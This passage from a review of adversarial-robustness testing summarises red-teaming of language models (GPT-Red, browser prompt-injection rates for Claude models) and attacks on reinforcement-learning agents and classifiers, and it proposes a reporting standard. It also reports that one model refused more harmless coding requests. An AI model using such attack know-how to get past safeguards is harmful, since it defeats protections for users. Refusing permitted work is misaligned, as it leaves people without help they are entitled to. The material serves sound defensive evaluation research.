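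They then used the finished attacker, GPT-Red, to produce attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the new model failed a sixth as often on the hardest test of direct attacks, which come through the user's own message, as the company's best model of four months earlier. The remaining failures depend heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
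|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct attacks | 0.05% |
| A class of attack that had succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 | 4% |
| GPT-Red's attacks in scenarios from a public competition | under 4% |
| People's attacks from the same competition | 0% |
| Strong attacks and kinds of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |

For the last row, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept some sets of tasks and all coding-agent tasks out of training. Scoring errors account for some of these failures, but the row still shows that the 0.05% does not carry over to harder attacks or unfamiliar tasks. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the competition test, but it had finished training before GPT-5.6 learned to resist it. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, as a new attacker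 was for KataGo.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and reports that its ordinary abilities were unaffected, but gives no figures. The defenders had to finish their original tasks to earn a reward, so refusing everything would have been a poor strategy in training.

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning to train its models to ignore instructions planted in simulated web pages. In its 2025 tests of a browser extension, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 13.8% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against the newer Opus 4.5. Improved safeguards, including classifiers that scan what the models read, reduced these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%, a larger drop than the change of model produced.

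Anthropic says a success rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed 76% of the time, although failures probably cluster in a few environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the later Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If these are a fair sample, the true share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed is below about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

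There has been less progress on users who hide their own intentions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and on attempts to obtain forbidden content, the two features that make intent hard to judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model yet on an outside test of prompt injection, but that it did only about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. Safety instructions at the start of the conversation improved its handling of harmful requests. In coding, a security engineer testing a company's defences and a criminal planning to break in may ask for the same program. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the harmless ones.

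## How tests overstate robustness

Developers often test a defence on attacks that are older than the defence. This makes the test too easy, because the developers could design the defence with those attacks in mind, while the attackers knew nothing about the defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that other researchers quickly broke most published defences for classifiers. It recommends adaptive attacks, which are designed or retrained against the defence under test.

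Agents show the same pattern. Robots trained with SA regularisation did well under the attacks available in 2020 but much worse under the learned adversaries that Zhang and colleagues introduced the next year. Hardened versions of KataGo beat old adversaries but lost to new ones. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests.

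Testing more inputs at random can still miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly. But a search can also miss failures if the attack is poorly tuned. An attack's default settings come from tests on earlier models, so they may work badly on a new defence even if the attack could break it with different settings.

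### 2,328 attackers for each agent

A learned adversary needs especially careful tuning of settings such as its learning rate and how much it explores. Poor settings produce a weak attacker, which makes the victim look robust.

Andam and colleagues measured how much these choices matter when they compared Advis with five other training methods. They trained the adversary of Sun and colleagues with 432 different settings against each of six agents. They then listed the strongest 5% of settings (about 22) for each agent and found little overlap between the lists. Settings tuned on one agent may therefore produce a weak attacker against another, so a new defence can look better than an old one only because the attacker's settings suited the old one.

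Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 attackers per agent. Andam and colleagues used 2,328, from 776 settings with three random starts each. They used three kinds of attack, and the table shows how often each kind gave the lowest return in the 18 pairings of robot and training method. The processor times are for one agent on one robot. They come from a companion paper, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, which used the same attackers.

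| Attack | Attackers | Processor hours | Times strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director and actor, from Sun and colleagues | 1,296 | 935 | 1 |
| Learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues | 600 | 275 | 7 |
| Gradient of a learned value network | 432 | 172 | 10 |

The attack that took two thirds of the processor time was the strongest only once, although some of the margins were tiny. But no single kind of attack would have been enough. With only the attack that needed the least computation, the Walker trained with Advis would have scored 3,190 instead of 2,155. Using different kinds of attack therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of attackers.

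Trying fewer settings saves time but can miss the strongest attack. Andam and colleagues tried up to 56 randomly chosen settings for the attack that needed the least compute. They never found a stronger attacker than the full set of 144 settings had produced, though larger samples came closer.

### Averages that hide failures

An average over many attackers can be misleading, because a real attacker would use the best attack available. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 5,000 against 98 attackers out of 100 and nothing against the other two, while a second agent earns 4,000 against all of them. The first agent has the higher mean (4,900) and the higher median, but an attacker who finds either of the two successful attacks can reduce its reward to zero every time. In one of Andam and colleagues' comparisons, an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers scored better on both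 the mean and the median than one that never did.

They therefore report the lowest return and the average return against a small share of the strongest attackers. In the example above, the first agent averages 0 against the strongest 2% of attackers, and the second averages 4,000. Against the strongest 10%, both average 4,000. The best share to use depends on how much harm a rare failure would do.

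Their scores can still hide an agent's failures against a single attacker. They ran 1,000 episodes with each attacker and reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results. An agent that earns 5,000 in four out of five episodes and falls over immediately in the fifth would score 5,000, because the interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of episodes.

The way agents were selected probably raised the scores too. Andam and colleagues trained several versions of each agent, tested the most promising ones against the full set of attackers, and reported the version that did best. This favours versions that happened to do well against those particular attackers. Training a new set of attackers against the chosen version would remove the advantage.

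A comparison can also make a new defence look stronger than it is by testing weak versions of its rivals. Advis came first on Walker in the original comparison, which tested other methods without SA regularisation. The companion paper added SA regularisation to other methods and repeated the test. On Walker, this raised WocaR-RL's lowest return from 185 to 4,444 and RADIAL's from 543 to 3,977, both far above the 2,155 for Advis. A new version of RADIAL that adjusts its penalty weight during training reached 4,644.

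Errors in shared code can weaken a method without anyone noticing. Andam and colleagues found a mistake in the original code for SA regularisation, in the search for the worst observation. Early in training, the code added far too little of the random noise needed to start this search. Most later projects built on that code and copied the mistake.

### Filters that do more harm than the attacks

Some defences leave the agent unchanged and filter its observations. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and on the driving simulation Highway. They trained three agents for each task and ran each agent with every pairing of attack and defence, including no attack and no defence. With three attacks and seven defences, this makes 192 combinations.

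Each score below is an agent's average return over attack sizes from 0 to 0.05, divided by its return with no attack and no defence. A score of 1 means no loss. Unlike the DQN agents, the SAC (soft actor-critic) agents set continuous controls, such as the strength of an engine. "Smoothing" averages the last three observations, "rounding" stores each number less precisely, and the "detector" replaces suspicious observations with the last one that seemed normal.

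| Agent and attack | No defence | Smoothing | Rounding | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander DQN, PGD | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.43 | −2.02 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highway SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

On LunarLander, the detector did far more harm than the attacks, perhaps because the agent kept steering by old readings. Smoothing gave the best results there and recovered much of what the SAC agent lost under PGD. On Highway, the attacks did not hurt the SAC agent at all, but smoothing cut its return by almost half, which contradicts Mohan and colleagues' conclusion that smoothing is consistently strong.

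A ratio can also mislead when the agent is poor to begin with, as two other agents show. On LunarLander, a PPO agent played so badly that attacks raised its undefended score to between 1.28 and 1.47. On Highway, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every filter, including those that ruined the SAC agent. It may have done much the same thing whatever it observed, like the coin-toss policy in the three-state world.

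The good results for smoothing may not hold under an adaptive attack either. RoAd-RL computes each attack from the policy alone and applies the filter afterwards, so the attacks do not account for smoothing. An attacker who raises one reading by 0.03 shifts the average of three readings by only 0.01, but raising three readings in a row by 0.03 shifts the average by the full 0.03. The environments are also simple, with observations of 8 and 25 numbers, and none of the attackers learned from experience. The results are better evidence that filters can do harm than that smoothing protects an agent.

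### Gradients that lead nowhere

In the table above, FGSM's single step did more damage to the DQN agent than PGD's ten. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists this as a warning sign, because a multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one. The step size in RoAd-RL may explain the result. Each PGD step covers a tenth of the permitted change, so PGD reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction, while FGSM reaches it in one step.

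With a defended model, the same sign can indicate gradient masking, which means that the gradients no longer lead toward nearby adversarial examples even though those examples still exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives the image. Changing a pixel from 0.520 to 0.521 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and FGSM doesn't change the image. But changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the classifier's input from 0.5 to 0.6. An attacker can find such changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding weren't there.

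Athalye and colleagues examined nine classifier defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

Their other warning signs are easy to check. A test is suspect if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or if allowing larger changes doesn't make an attack succeed more often. With no limit on the changes, an attack should always succeed. Researchers don't always run these checks. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a more recent defence whose loss went up and down so sharply that gradient attacks got stuck, a problem that two existing tests would have revealed.

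### Whether reinforcement learning itself makes a model robust

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning instead of the usual method. The network received an image, sampled a label from its own probabilities, and got a reward of 1 if the label was correct. To make it explore, they replaced half of its choices with random labels during training. Each image was a separate episode with one decision, so the network's choice didn't affect which image it received next.

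The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two networks of the same design. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the attacks in different rows may allow different changes. The last two rows are an exception because they use the same attack.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| A stronger gradient attack, from AutoAttack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
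| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD images made against the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| PGD images made against the reinforcement-learning network | 48.5% | 48.8% |

Reinforcement learning seems to give a large advantage under PGD, but the advantage almost disappears under the other attacks. In the last two rows, images made to fool the ordinary network also fooled the reinforcement-learning network more than 90% of the time, while images made directly against it did so only about half the time. Adversarial examples for this network therefore existed within the permitted limit, but PGD often failed to find them, so the PGD result overstates the network's robustness.

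Another reason to doubt the 55.8% is that PGD could shift every colour value in the image by up to about 0.126, four times the usual limit of 8/255. With a limit that large, a working attack should almost always succeed against a network without adversarial training.

Zou and colleagues also compared the gradients at successive steps of the PGD search. On the ordinary network, the gradients pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). On the reinforcement-learning network, the similarity was about −0.2 and the gradients were about a sixth as large, so the search's steps were small and partly undid each other.

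A network trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training kept 32.4% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for a network with adversarial training alone. On images made to fool the ordinary network, it kept 30.9%, compared with 9.5%. Masked gradients can't explain these gains, because neither test uses the tested network's gradients. But the reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 passes through the data and the others for 100. Training both kinds for equally long would show whether reinforcement learning or the extra adversarial training caused the gains.

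Results on agents give little reason to think that reinforcement learning protects a model. Huang and colleagues attacked Atari agents that had all been trained with it, and tiny changes still defeated them. For both classifiers and agents, testers can distinguish robustness from a difficult search by also attacking without the model's gradients. For a classifier, they can use images made against other networks, random search, and attacks that need only the model's answers. For an agent, they can use the learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which learns from the victim's behaviour alone. If any of these finds failures that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack's result is weak evidence of robustness. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for their networks might reveal further weaknesses.

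### A standard for reporting

A convincing test trains new attackers against the final model, including any filters. These attackers must be separate from the ones that the developers used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. Carlini and colleagues add that the attacker should know how the defence works. The developer may keep secret only something small and easy to replace, such as random noise drawn afresh for each input.

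A test report should state how much computation the attackers used, which kinds of attack and settings the testers tried, and how large a change they allowed. If the only attacker trained for an hour, its failure is weak evidence of robustness. Ideally, the testers keep adding attackers and training time until the worst result stops getting worse. This can take a lot of computation. The full set of attackers took 1,382 processor hours for each agent on each robot, while training most of the agents took under three hours. A group without the computing resources for this can still report how much it searched, so that readers don't mistake a small search for a thorough one.

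Testers should report the system's worst score against any attacker as the main result, along with the share of episodes that ended badly. The lowest of many scores is partly bad luck, so they should rerun the strongest attackers on new episodes. In dialogue, an attack may seem strongest because a judge model made mistakes, so people should check the replies before counting it.

A robustness report should give a system's performance without an attack as well as its worst result under attack, both measured with the defence switched on. Otherwise a filter that ruins the agent's performance, or an assistant that refuses everything, can pass as a good defence. For the Walker agent trained with Advis, the report would give a return of 4,627 without an attack and 2,155 under the strongest of 2,328 attackers, which took 1,382 processor hours to train and run. It would also need to include the share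 of episodes in which the robot fell, and results against a new set of attackers that were not used to choose that version of the agent.
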